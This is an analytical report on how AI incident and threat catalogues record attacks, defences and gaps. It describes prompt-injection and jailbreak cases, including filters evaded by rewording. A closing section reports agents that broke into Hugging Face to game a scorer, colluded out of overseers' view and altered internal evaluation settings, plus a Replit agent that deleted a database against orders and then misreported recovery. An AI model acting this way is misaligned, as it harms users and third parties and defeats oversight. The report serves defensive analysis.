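Misalignment is much rarer among recorded incidents. The AI Incident Database displays MIT's codes for 988 incidents. Of these, 261 are in MIT's seventh domain, including 253 under lack of capability or robustness. That leaves at most eight incidents, less than 1% of the total, for misalignment and the domain's other subdomains combined. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that none of the classifications on the database's site covers every incident, so the newer incidents in MIT's own tracker could change the figure.

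Misaligned behaviour may have harmed few people so far. But AIID's rules also exclude failures that occur only in testing, and news reports seldom explain why a system failed. If a newspaper reported only that an assistant had deleted a family's bills, the software could reasonably classify the failure as a lack of capability, even if the assistant had understood the request and taken a shortcut.

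The experts put the chance of a misalignment catastrophe at about 17% without additional measures and 9% with them. The first figure is higher than the 12.8% for false information, yet false information is in the top five by mean severity and misalignment is not. The experts must therefore have also given misalignment a greater chance than false information of doing fairly little harm. On these estimates, a government should put misalignment first if it most wants to avoid the worst outcomes, and false information first if it wants to reduce average severity. Misalignment was also among the risks the experts disagreed about most, which Saeri and colleagues attribute to the lack of past cases from which to estimate its probability.

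## How do the catalogues link threats to defences, and is there evidence the defences work?

ATLAS, OWASP and the MIT AI Risk Initiative all publish lists of defences, and the AI Incident Database (AIID) keeps some record of what people did after an incident. ATLAS grades attacks by evidence, but none of the four appears to grade defences that way, so a company that picks a defence from a list still has to find out whether it works.

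Outside tests of the defences are scarce. In one from June 2026, a filter that had stopped every jailbreak in a small trial stopped a fifth of the jailbreaks in a larger set, and a twentieth after a language model reworded them.

### Where each catalogue puts its defences

ATLAS gives each mitigation its own entry, with links to the techniques it should counter. *MITRE ATLAS Course of Action* is a 2024 copy of these entries from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. One entry advises companies to publish less technical detail about their machine learning systems, because attackers can use it to choose targets and tailor attacks. A link labelled "mitigates" connects this advice to a technique and has the tag "almost-certain", from a vocabulary for expressing likelihood. The tag more likely expresses confidence that the mitigation and the technique belong together than confidence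 that the measure works.

In September 2025 ATLAS had 26 mitigations for 112 techniques and sub-techniques, according to MITRE. By November it had 32 for 140, according to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI. Both releases had slightly more than four techniques or sub-techniques per mitigation. Unless many techniques have no defence, most mitigations must be general enough to cover several attacks.

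In MITRE's July 2026 data file, each technique links to the tactics it serves and to any broader technique it belongs to, but not to defences. To find the techniques with no listed mitigation, a reader has to collect the links from the mitigations and see which techniques are missing. Sorting those techniques by maturity grade would show which ones attackers have already used, and these would deserve attention first.

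A missing link between a threat and a defence isn't always an oversight, though. MITRE notes that attackers can do some of their preparation offline, which makes it hard to prevent. For example, a company can't stop an attacker from training a practice copy of its model on his own computer.

OWASP includes defences in each entry on its list. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, a reference page for programmers, gives three examples: guardrails, which filter what enters or leaves a model; least-privilege access, which gives a system only the tools its job requires; and checks on a model's output before another program uses it. According to Invicti, the 2026 entry on unbounded consumption warns that limiting the number of requests is no longer enough, because a single request can now be very expensive. It recommends spending caps, limits based on the amount of text a model processes, and circuit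 breakers that halt a runaway agent.

In September 2026 OWASP took over the Agent Control Standard, a donated project that extends OWASP's advice to enforcement while an agent is running. The standard could help developers turn a recommendation into a working control, but adopting it is not evidence that the control stops attacks.

AIID has no comparable list of defences. Its records include later recalls and lawsuits, so a reader can learn how a company, court or regulator responded. But a record may describe a repair without showing whether it would stop the next attack.

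The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists defences in a separate database, the AI Risk Mitigation Map. A draft taxonomy groups them by type of control, such as governance, technical or operational measures, instead of by the attack they address. A prototype called the AI Risk Navigator connects the mitigations to MIT's data on risks, incidents and laws. In published instructions, MIT tells AI assistants that answer questions about its data to "clearly separate mitigation actions from evidence about their effectiveness", a distinction that human readers also need to make.

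### What a defender learns about prompt injection

If the maker of the household's email assistant wants to stop the white-letter email, the ATLAS case studies are probably the most useful starting point, because several describe nearly the same attack.

In August 2024 researchers at Zenity sent an email containing false bank details to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that searches its user's messages. When the user asked for a supplier's account number, Copilot gave the attacker's number and cited the email as a trustworthy source. According to MITRE's case study, Microsoft said it was investigating and continuously improving its protections. The case study explains how the attack works but doesn't identify which change would have stopped it.

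Zenity's researchers also built a customer service agent with another Microsoft product and got it to email out private customer data. Microsoft fixed the problem quickly. MITRE adds that the researchers' prompts no longer work but "other prompts may still be effective", so a vendor can report a successful repair even if the underlying weakness remains.

Evidence that a defence stopped a real attack is rarer. One case study covers a commercial phishing website detector that Norton's researchers examined in 2022. Attackers had altered the logos on their fake sites, which fooled the model meant to detect imitations of well-known brands. Other parts of the detector still flagged the sites. This is a good argument for using several different checks, though researchers would have had more trouble finding any sites that fooled every part.

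In a second case, however, the defence failed. Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, used a scanner that had to read a whole file before judging whether it was safe. Attackers damaged their files so that the malicious part ran before the file failed to load, and the scanner did not flag them. Hugging Face removed the models and changed the scanner, but MITRE warns that other malicious files may still get through.

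OWASP offers more direct advice. Its 2025 entry on prompt injection began by advising developers to define the model's role and tell it to ignore attempts to change its core instructions. OWASP conceded in the same entry that "it is unclear if there are fool-proof methods of prevention", as quoted in *OWASP LLM01:2025*, a commentary on the list. The assistant's maker could reasonably add such an instruction, since it takes almost no effort, but shouldn't rely on it to protect a bank account.

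AIID might give the maker a report of a similar theft and the bank's response to it. MIT's database would give the maker general types of control, and the maker would have to work out which ones apply to a hidden instruction in an email.

### Why defences have no maturity grade

MITRE's May 2026 release of ATLAS added new mitigations and the filter for technique maturity (Cunningham, 2026, *Secure AI v2 Release*). The maturity grades apply only to attacks, so readers can filter out attacks that have worked only in a laboratory but cannot do the same for defences.

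MITRE could write a similar scale for defences. A defence might be graded feasible if it stopped an attack in a laboratory, demonstrated if it held up against a red team that knew about it, and realized if it had stopped a real attacker. But this scale would be less informative than the one for attacks, because a single theft proves that a method of theft can work, whereas a filter can stop a thousand malicious emails and miss the next one. A useful grade would need to include the share of attacks the defence stopped and whether the attackers had tried to get around it.

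### What a mapping between frameworks proves

In earlier editions of the OWASP list, each entry had its own links to other frameworks. The 2026 edition replaces these with one appendix that maps all ten risks to nine frameworks, which Invicti lists. Each mapping refers to a fixed version of the other framework, so it doesn't silently become wrong when that framework changes.

| Framework | What it mainly provides |
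|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Attacks on AI systems |
| MITRE ATT&CK | Attacks on ordinary computer systems |
| MITRE CWE | Types of software weakness |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Risks from AI agents |
| OWASP GenAI Data Security | Guidance on data risks in generative AI |
| OWASP AIVSS | Severity scores for individual flaws |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Steps for managing AI risk in an organisation |
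| NIST AI 600-1 | A version of those steps for generative AI |
| CSA AI Controls Matrix | Controls for AI systems |

NIST is the American standards institute, and CSA is the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Only the last three frameworks in the table are mainly about what an organisation should do. Most of the others describe or score dangers, so a mapping to them often connects one account of a threat to another. Such a mapping still saves work, because a company that already tracks attacks with ATLAS can use it to find the relevant OWASP entry.

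OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including ISO standards and the EU's AI Act. OWASP says organisations can use it to see which controls address which risks and to look for gaps in their coverage.

A control's place on such a map shows only that somebody judged it relevant to a risk. The company still has to adopt the control, set it up properly and apply it everywhere the attack could arrive. If the assistant's maker matches excessive agency to a control that limits payments but sets the limit at €5,000, an auditor could truthfully mark the risk as covered even though the limit wouldn't stop the thief from taking the €400.

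Lists of laws have the same limitation. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), produced with Georgetown's CSET, classifies over 1,000 documents from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, regulations and standards. It sorts them by the risks, industries and organisations they cover, the stage of an AI system's life, and legislative status. Legislative status matters because a bill that never passed gives no protection.

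Researchers can use the governance map to check whether lawmakers neglect the same risks that the frameworks in MIT's repository do. AI welfare and interactions between AI systems are among the risks those frameworks mention least. But the number of documents that address a risk is a poor measure of protection, because ten voluntary standards may do less than one law that a regulator enforces.

### Switching on one defence at a time

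Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, tested which defences stop which OWASP risks. Companies usually install several defences together and report a single score, which hides how much each one contributes. Maiorano built four simple programs that respond to requests as a chatbot service would, each with a different set of defences:

- The first had no defences, and revealed its hidden instructions when a request contained the word "verbatim".
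- The second had only a refusal filter, which looked for phrases from known attacks and returned a fixed refusal.
- The third had only budget controls: a cap on the length of answers, a single permitted model, and a limit of five requests per second from any one address.
- The fourth had the filter and the budget controls, required a login to see the list of tools, and removed passwords and personal data from messages.

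None of these four programs contained a language model. A scanner sent 17 kinds of attack to each program, in ten runs. Maiorano fixed the attacks before the first run so nobody could adjust them to fit the results. The attacks covered five of the ten risks on OWASP's 2025 list.

The table shows the number of findings per run. A finding is one response that reveals a weakness, so a single attack can produce several.

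| Risk | No defences | Refusal filter | Budget controls | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection and jailbreaks | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| System prompt leakage | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

All ten runs gave the same counts because the programs always respond the same way. Repeating the test showed the scanner was consistent, but it added no evidence about how real chatbots would behave.

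Maiorano credits the filter with stopping jailbreaks and prompt leakage, and the budget controls with stopping disclosure and runaway consumption. The table's evidence for the filter is weaker than it seems, because jailbreaks and prompt leakage also disappeared under the budget controls. The scanner sent requests so quickly that it hit the limit of five per second, and the program rejected the later attacks whatever they contained. An attacker who sent requests more slowly could have got through. Maiorano points out that a company might later raise such a limit for its heaviest users and reopen a leak it hadn't known about.

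The result for excessive agency also covers less than its name suggests. The scanner checked whether a stranger could see the list of tools, including those for sending email or deleting things, without logging in. An assistant could pass that test and still pay €400 to a thief, because the thief's email reaches it through its owner's inbox.

### The same attacks in different words

The filter scored perfectly against jailbreaks because its patterns already covered at least five of the six in the test, including requests to enter a "developer mode" and an appeal that involves the user's grandmother.

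For a harder test, Maiorano assembled 60 attacks and told Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write five new versions of each that kept the purpose but avoided the trigger words. Maiorano sent the requests slowly enough to stay under the rate limit. The table shows how many the refusal filter blocked.

| Risk | Original attacks blocked | Reworded attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection and jailbreaks | 4 of 20 (20%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
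| System prompt leakage | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |

The filter blocked none of the attacks in the other three categories, before or after rewording.

The numbers are small, so the 95% confidence interval for the original jailbreaks is wide, from 8% to 42%. Maiorano reports that both drops are statistically significant, with *p*-values of 0.04 and 0.02, but that calculation treats the reworded attacks as independent. Each original produced five of them, so the evidence is weaker than the *p*-values suggest. Maiorano also checked only 15 of the 300 new versions by hand to see whether they kept their original purpose. The direction of the result is still easy to believe, because a filter that looks for particular phrases will miss attacks that avoid them.

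The claim that budget controls resist rewording has less support. Their block rate was 0% to begin with, so this experiment could not have shown a drop. The claim may well be true, since a cap on the length of an answer applies however the question is worded.

Maiorano also put a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, behind the full set of defences, and the block rates were identical to the filter's. Maiorano concludes that the model's own safety training added nothing measurable in this setup, and warns against extending that to safety training in general. Even the limited conclusion may go too far, because the test counted an attack as blocked only if the reply contained the phrase "cannot help with that" or the server returned one of two error codes. If Gemini refused in different words, the test would have counted the attack as a success. Maiorano didn't test the model without the filter, and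 a result for one 2025 model is weak evidence about its successors.

The test also left out supply chain attacks, poisoning, careless output handling, vector weaknesses and misinformation, which need different kinds of target. In all six jailbreaks the attacker addressed the chatbot directly, so the assistant's maker would learn nothing about instructions hidden in an email. Still, switching on one defence at a time is a good design, and a company could repeat it on a copy of its real product with several hundred attacks of its own.

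### When "covered" means two ways out of eight

Conventional security has had the same problem with coverage for longer. Security teams often colour a chart of ATT&CK techniques green wherever they have a rule for detecting the technique. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) explains why the defence against a technique marked green can still be weak, and presents a way to measure that defence.

In Feffer's example, an intruder creates a scheduled task on a Windows computer so that a program runs later. The intruder can do this with the PowerShell scripting tool, by editing the registry, from the command line, or with a task definition file. MITRE calls each way of carrying out a technique an *implementation*. If a technique has eight known implementations and a company's rules detect two, its coverage is 2/8, even though the chart shows the technique as green.

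The measure also accounts for the quality of each signal. *Robustness* is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid triggering the rule. A rule that looks for a particular file name is not very robust, because the attacker can rename the file. *Precision* is how well the signal separates attacks from normal activity. A rule that flags every new scheduled task would be hard to avoid, but it would overwhelm the security team with false alarms.

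MITRE's calculator works out these measures automatically from a company's detection rules. It relies on a catalogue of implementations that MITRE built from ATT&CK and a public collection of attack tests, with the help of a language model. The 2/8 figure is an illustration, so it doesn't show how weak typical coverage is. The fraction also gives each implementation the same weight, however often intruders use it, so it can overstate or understate protection. Covering two of eight might be adequate, for example, if nearly all intruders use those two.

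The same approach would suit prompt injection. An attacker can hide an instruction in white text, an image, an attached document or a web page that the assistant visits. If a filter looks only for white text, the assistant's maker could mark prompt injection as covered after dealing with only one of these four methods. But counting would be harder than for scheduled tasks, because an attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways. Maiorano's rewordings resemble Feffer's renamed file because in each case the attacker makes an easy change and the rule stops working.

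### Limiting the damage

In its 2026 edition, OWASP tells developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" (quoted by Invicti) and instead to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. *OWASP's 2026 LLM Top 10*, a commentary from the security company Mend, calls this a bigger change than anything in the rankings, because the industry had spent two years trying to improve the model.

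The argument starts from what Soroko told ReversingLabs: no measure against prompt injection is certain to work. Attackers can try again at almost no cost. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a filter stops 99.9% of malicious emails, *p* is 0.001, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 emails succeeds is about 63%. Sending the same email 1,000 times would not help the attacker much, because the filter would probably treat every copy alike, but a language model can write 1,000 different emails.

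The expected loss is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed and the loss from each success. Limiting the damage reduces the loss from each success. If thieves send 10,000 emails to the assistant's users, 1% succeed, and each success costs €400, the expected loss is €40,000.

| Defence | Share that succeed | Loss from each success | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 1% | €400 | €40,000 |
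| Better filter | 0.1% | €400 | €4,000 |
| Cap on losses | 1% | €50 | €5,000 |
| Both | 0.1% | €50 | €500 |

In this invented example, the filter saves slightly more than the cap, so the figures support using both rather than giving up on the model. The cap is more dependable because the bank enforces it with ordinary software that doesn't read the email, so nothing written in the email can change its rules.

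The same thinking applies to secrets. In Maiorano's test, the filter blocked none of the reworded requests for hidden instructions. According to SC Media, OWASP advises developers to assume that people can discover these instructions, to keep passwords out of them, and never to rely on them alone to control access. If a developer follows that advice, a leak does little harm, so the filter matters much less.

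But limits on damage can fail too. The household's bank holds only payments above €50, so a thief could have the assistant make eight payments of €50. The bank would also need a cap on the total. A case study from MITRE describes another failure, in Google's former chatbot Bard. A browser rule restricted where Bard's pages could send requests, which should have stopped an injected instruction from sending a user's conversation to a stranger. A researcher put the receiving program on a domain that Google owned, so the rule allowed the request. Google later fixed the flaw.

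Asking a user to confirm an action does little good if the user already believes the false information behind it. In Zenity's Copilot exercise, the assistant showed the user false bank details with a convincing source, and she would have made the transfer herself. Comparing the account number with a list of the company's known suppliers would have been a better check than asking her to confirm.

Limits also make an assistant less useful. An owner who has to approve every payment gets little help with her bills, and one who gets thirty requests a day will probably stop reading them. Limits can't prevent some harms, such as those caused by an owner believing false medical advice from her assistant, because there is no point where software could apply a limit.

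The arguments for OWASP's advice are stronger than the measurements supporting it. Maiorano's test included only one defence that restricted access to tools, a login for the tool list, and did not check whether an assistant with legitimate access would misuse the tools. The advice is sound enough to follow without waiting for better data when separate software can check an action before it happens, as with payments and deletions. Developers still depend mostly on improving the model when it gives answers that people simply read and believe.

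## Which threats and events are missing when the catalogues are compared?

A company that plans its defences from a catalogue prepares only for the threats in it. Researchers have looked for gaps by comparing the catalogues with one another, with research papers and with an AI developer's private records. They found attacks in the AI Incident Database (AIID) that were missing from ATLAS, and very few cases in AIID of biased decisions or of models that slowly become less accurate.

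Merging the two catalogues would add the missing attacks to ATLAS. It would do little about the missing bias cases, because both catalogues depend mostly on what people notice and make public.

### Attacks that ATLAS lacked

*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) compared ATLAS with AIID, research papers and software repositories. The paper collected 93 attack scenarios: 26 from ATLAS (all of its case studies at the time), 12 from AIID and 55 from research papers. It calls all 93 "real-world", but the ATLAS cases include red-team exercises, and many attacks in research papers have only been carried out in the laboratory.

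An automated search of the AIID for words such as "attack" returned 254 records from 2018 to 2024. The researchers kept the 18 that matched a tactic or technique in ATLAS or ATT&CK, then removed duplicates, which left 12. ATLAS had no case study for any of the 12, and adding them all would have enlarged its collection by almost half.

This method could find cases missing from ATLAS but not missing techniques, because the researchers discarded every record that did not fit a known technique. Many of the 236 discarded records were probably irrelevant, since the word "attack" also appears in stories about violence. But if AIID contained a record of a new attack method, the researchers would have discarded it too.

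Foundjem and colleagues relied mainly on papers to find new techniques. Their search returned 4,820 articles. They drew a random sample of 300 and had OpenAI's GPT-4o extract the attack methods from it. A sample of that size is good for estimating how common a topic is, but it can easily miss rare ones. A method that appears in only five of the 4,820 articles has about a 73% chance of being absent from the sample.

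The threats listed as missing from ATLAS include stealing a model through a commercial service, leaks of memorised training data, and attacks that use a model's own preferences between answers to improve a malicious prompt. ATLAS already has sub-techniques for copying a model by querying it and for reconstructing training data, so the first two are at most missing variants of these. The third is more likely to be a real gap.

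Some of the labels also look unreliable. Foundjem and colleagues describe one software flaw, CVE-2024-3099, as a problem with duplicate model names in one passage, a way of smuggling web requests in another, and an attack that swaps synonyms in a third. In their worked example, GPT-4o's justification for its label for that flaw includes an ATLAS entry numbered IMP-T1645, but the technique numbers in MITRE's data file begin with "AML". The study also gives a total of 854 software repositories, but its counts of 845 from GitHub and 11 from a Python database add up to 856.

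The 12 missing cases are the most useful result because anyone can check them against ATLAS. MITRE may have since added some of them, as the number of case studies in ATLAS has more than doubled.

Security vendors also publish comparisons. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) rates several frameworks on seven dimensions. It gives ATLAS a "no" on four, including content safety and the risks of multiple agents and tools, and gives Cisco's own framework a "yes" on all seven. The rating for agents and tools was already too harsh when Cisco published it, because MITRE had added 14 agent techniques to ATLAS three months earlier. The rating for content safety is fairer, because ATLAS covers little of the toxic or dangerous text that a model may produce.

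### Checking ATT&CK against a developer's records

AI developers can see attacks that never become public. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They extracted 13,873 observations of what the account holders did with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and matched each to an ATT&CK technique.

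Every observation had a match in ATT&CK, but this is weaker evidence of full coverage than it seems. The researchers first summarised each account's activity and then extracted the techniques, so behaviour that was not a technique could be lost. ATT&CK had no entry for one such behaviour they found, in which an AI agent runs many stages of an attack by itself and decides what to do next.

The main example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. The attackers used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used, but the campaign scored 100, the maximum on Anthropic's risk scale, because an AI agent carried out so much of it. An analyst who had only the list of techniques could not have distinguished the campaign from far less dangerous activity.

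The study used version 18 of ATT&CK, and the AI techniques that MITRE added in version 20 may have closed part of the gap.

The accounts are not a representative sample of AI-assisted crime. Anthropic chose them because it had enough detail about them to analyse, and its records cannot include attackers who used another company's model or ran one on their own computers.

### Few cases of bias or drift

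ATLAS and ATT&CK exclude harm that happens without an attacker, so finding little of it is more surprising in AIID. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) sorted 133 AIID incidents from 30 May to 17 November 2025 into nine kinds of threat.

| Kind of threat | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 81 | 61% |
| Unreliable outputs | 36 | 27% |
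| Supply chain | 7 | 5% |
| The other six combined | 9 | 7% |

The other six are poisoning, privacy, adversarial inputs, theft of intellectual property, bias, and *drift*, which is a model's gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes. For example, a model that forecasts a shop's sales might drift if customers' habits changed after training.

Huwyler concludes that academics pay too much attention to adversarial attacks, while most real failures are misuse or unreliable outputs. The evidence for the claim about academics is weak because Huwyler does not report how many of the 47 main sources reviewed dealt with each threat, so there is no figure to compare with the incident counts.

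The claim about real failures has a different problem. Huwyler attributes the low counts for bias and drift to reporting bias, since companies often don't disclose these failures. That is plausible, but it would mean the counts can't show which failures are most common, only which become public.

The paper also contradicts itself. According to the methods section, the incidents date from 2019 to 2025 and unreliable outputs and bias were the most common, but the results cover less than six months and list misuse as the most common. Huwyler counts it as validation that every incident fitted one of the nine categories, but categories this broad would fit almost any incident. The paper also gives no measure of whether a second person would have sorted the incidents in the same way.

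MIT classified 1,498 AIID incidents and put 16% under discrimination and toxicity, a larger share than Huwyler found for bias and five other threats combined. Part of the difference arises because Huwyler counts unsafe content as an unreliable output. The growth of deepfakes and AI-written scams could explain some of the rest by reducing the share of everything else.

### How an event becomes a record

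An event appears in an incident database only if someone notices it, someone discloses it, a news outlet or court publishes it, and an editor or program classifies it as an AI incident. When the household's assistant sends €400 to a thief, the owner might not notice the payment. If she does, she might tell only her bank, which has no reason to tell a newspaper. A reporter who did hear about it might call it ordinary online fraud without mentioning the assistant.

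The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 motions that cite court cases an AI model made up, and tenant-screening software unfairly rejects 1,000 applicants. The last step in the table combines publication and classification.

| Step | Invented court cases | Unfair rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Someone notices | 900 (90%) | 200 (20%) |
| Someone discloses | 450 (50%) | 20 (10%) |
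| A database records | 90 (20%) | 4 (20%) |

The number of records is the number of events multiplied by the rate at each step:

records = events × *p*<sub>notice</sub> × *p*<sub>disclose</sub> × *p*<sub>record</sub>

A researcher who counted records would conclude that invented court cases were more than 22 times as common as unfair rejections, although the two were equally common. The gap comes from unequal disclosure, because the editors recorded the same share of the disclosed cases of each. Even if they recorded every disclosed case, the database would have 450 records of invented court cases and 20 of unfair rejections, the same ratio.

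This differs from OWASP's defence effect, in which the count is low because defenders prevented the harm. All 1,000 rejected tenants lost a flat.

A researcher who knew the three rates could estimate the true number of events by dividing the recorded count by all three, so 4 / (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 1,000. But nobody knows the rates for hidden harms. If people noticed only 5% of unfair rejections instead of 20%, the same four records would represent 4,000 events.

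Small counts also vary a lot by chance. A database that averages four records a year would usually get between one and eight, so a rise from three to six would be very little evidence of a real increase.

Trends can mislead even when the counts are large. If journalists became interested in tenant screening and twice as many victims came forward, the number of records would double even though the software treated people as before. Similarly, among accounts Anthropic banned, the share with a medium or higher risk score rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

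### What overlap between databases can show

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A researcher could try the same with two incident databases. If one has *n*<sub>1</sub> incidents, the other has *n*<sub>2</sub> and they share *m*, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*<sub>1</sub> × *n*<sub>2</sub> / *m*

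Suppose there are 1,000 motions with invented court cases. AIID has 90 of them, the OECD's monitor has 150, and 75 are in both. Estimating the total from this overlap gives 90 × 150 / 75 = 180, far below the true figure.

The method fails here because it assumes that being in one database does not make an event more likely to be in the other. AIID and the OECD both rely heavily on news reports, so famous cases tend to appear in both and obscure ones in neither. A large overlap would therefore reflect their similar sources, but could easily be mistaken for near-complete coverage. The calculation would work better with a source that doesn't depend on the press, such as court files or insurance claims.

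Matching the records would also take judgement, since AIID might record as one incident what the OECD records as two events. The OECD monitor's entry *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) has a heading for matching records in other databases, and such links would make the work much easier.

### Harms that rarely become records

Slow harms are harder to catalogue because they don't happen on a particular day. Huwyler calls drift a chronic condition, in contrast to an acute attack. A hospital's model that becomes slightly less accurate every month may never produce the traceable event that AIID requires.

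Diffuse harms affect many people slightly, so no single victim has much reason to complain. Socioeconomic and environmental harm, for example, makes up a far smaller share of AIID's incidents than of the risks in MIT's repository. Such a gap would be expected if incident databases missed most of this harm, but it does not prove that the harm is common, because authors can worry about things that seldom happen.

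Confidential events, including failures inside AI companies, become public only if the organisation involved discloses them or an outsider finds out. Anthropic's detailed records of 832 malicious accounts in a single year are the best evidence of how much can remain private, whereas ATT&CK listed 61 campaigns in total in October 2026. An account is a much smaller unit than a campaign, and many of the account holders may never have attacked anyone successfully, so the two numbers can't be used to calculate a rate. ATT&CK's campaign entries are also incomplete. According to MITRE's *Campaigns*, each contains only the techniques "available through open source reporting".

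There is weaker evidence that AIID misses events reported in languages other than English. Foundjem and colleagues name Forbes, the BBC, the New York Times and CNN as examples of the outlets behind AIID's records, and all four publish mainly in English. AIID's record of a breach of Mexican government systems cites two reports, both in English. These examples suggest a bias but don't measure it. A researcher could measure it by searching a month of Spanish-language news for events that meet AIID's rules and counting how many the database lacks.

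Events are most likely to be recorded when they have an identifiable victim, a public document, and someone who benefits from publicity. Court motions that cite invented cases, for example, have all three.

### One breach in several catalogues

The Mexican government breach reached the AI Incident Database partly by luck. Between December 2025 and January 2026, an unknown attacker used Claude to help break into government systems and reportedly stole 150 GB of data, including taxpayer and voter records. Gambit Security, a security company, discovered the breach while testing new ways to find hackers' activity online. According to a news report in the database, Gambit's researchers came across publicly accessible evidence that included the attacker's long conversations with Claude. If the attacker had kept those conversations private, outsiders might have learned of the theft but not of AI's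 part in it.

Gambit also had a reason to publicise its findings, which it released together with an announcement that it had raised $61 million. That doesn't make the findings false, but a victim that would rather keep quiet has no such incentive, and the OECD notes that the Mexican authorities denied the breach.

The catalogues recorded it at different times and gave the AI system different roles.

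| Catalogue | Date in 2026 | Classification | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | 25 February | Incident | Its use "directly contributed to the harm" |
| AIID | 28 March | Incident | Anthropic developed the system and hackers deployed it |
| OWASP round-up | 14 April | Excessive agency, sensitive information disclosure, tool misuse | A system with too much freedom, or whose tools someone misused |
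| ATT&CK | 13 October | Campaign | Assistance to an attacker |

The OECD's software treats the breach as established despite the denial, based on Gambit's report and expert analysis. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1430* (2026) is worded more cautiously, with "reportedly" and "allegedly" in its title. It lists ten harmed parties, including the tax service, the electoral institute and three state governments, but counts the whole campaign as one incident.

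The accounts also differ on whether the hackers used ChatGPT. The OECD's summary and SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* both say they did at times, while AIID names only Claude. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the hacker tried to use its models but they refused. OpenAI has an interest in saying its models refused, but its statement is also some independent evidence that the attacker existed.

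Otherwise, the entries do not confirm one another. AIID's two sources are Gambit's own article and a Bloomberg report on Gambit's findings, and the other catalogues probably rely on the same research. A reader who finds the breach in four catalogues might mistake what is mainly one piece of evidence for four.

Each cause points to a different defence. AIID's entry directs attention to Anthropic, which could try to detect such misuse earlier. OWASP's categories, which Claw Times lists, suggest giving AI systems fewer permissions. Fewer permissions would not have helped in Mexico, because the attacker wanted Claude to have the access it had.

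MITRE's ATT&CK entry for what appears to be the espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 lists AI among the capabilities the attackers obtained, alongside password crackers and network scanners. If MITRE treats the Mexican breach the same way, the lesson for other governments is to fix the same kinds of security weaknesses that let the attacker into the Mexican agencies, whichever tool found them.

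Nobody can tell from the catalogues whether the breach would have happened without Claude, although AIID's but-for test depends on the answer. A skilled hacker might have broken into the same systems unaided, though perhaps more slowly, or into fewer of them.

The case fits poorly in ATLAS. According to MITRE's data file, the ATLAS tactic for stealing data refers to AI artifacts and information about an AI system, and Mexican tax records are neither. Only the jailbreak clearly belongs there. ATLAS already gives jailbreaking its top evidence grade, so a full case study of the breach would not change that grade.

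## How would the catalogues record an AI system that misbehaves without an attacker?

The catalogues record misaligned behaviour fairly well when it harms an outsider who makes the harm public. Most of their rules exclude it if it stays inside a laboratory, is stopped by a safeguard, or builds up slowly.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, although nobody had told them to. The AI Incident Database (AIID) has one record of the break-in, and the OECD's monitor has at least eight entries that mention it. Agents also changed settings inside OpenAI that month, but both catalogues contain almost nothing about that.

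### Five cases

To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. *Did OpenAI's New Model "Go Rogue"?* (Newport, 2026) describes the test as 869 scenarios, most of which pair a computer system with a hacking challenge. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the agents' behaviour for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack's main purpose seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring program worked so the agents could fool it, rather than to steal answers.

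By 13 July the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) notes that none of the agents alerted a human at OpenAI. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced an intrusion, OpenAI connected the attack with its own tests.

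The second case took place inside OpenAI on 19 July. Five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Some of the five had probably not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's technical report attributes part of that day's activity to a different internal model, which was running in a separate test and used material that earlier agents had left behind.

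A year earlier, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, had tried a coding agent from the company Replit. By his account, he told it to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data.

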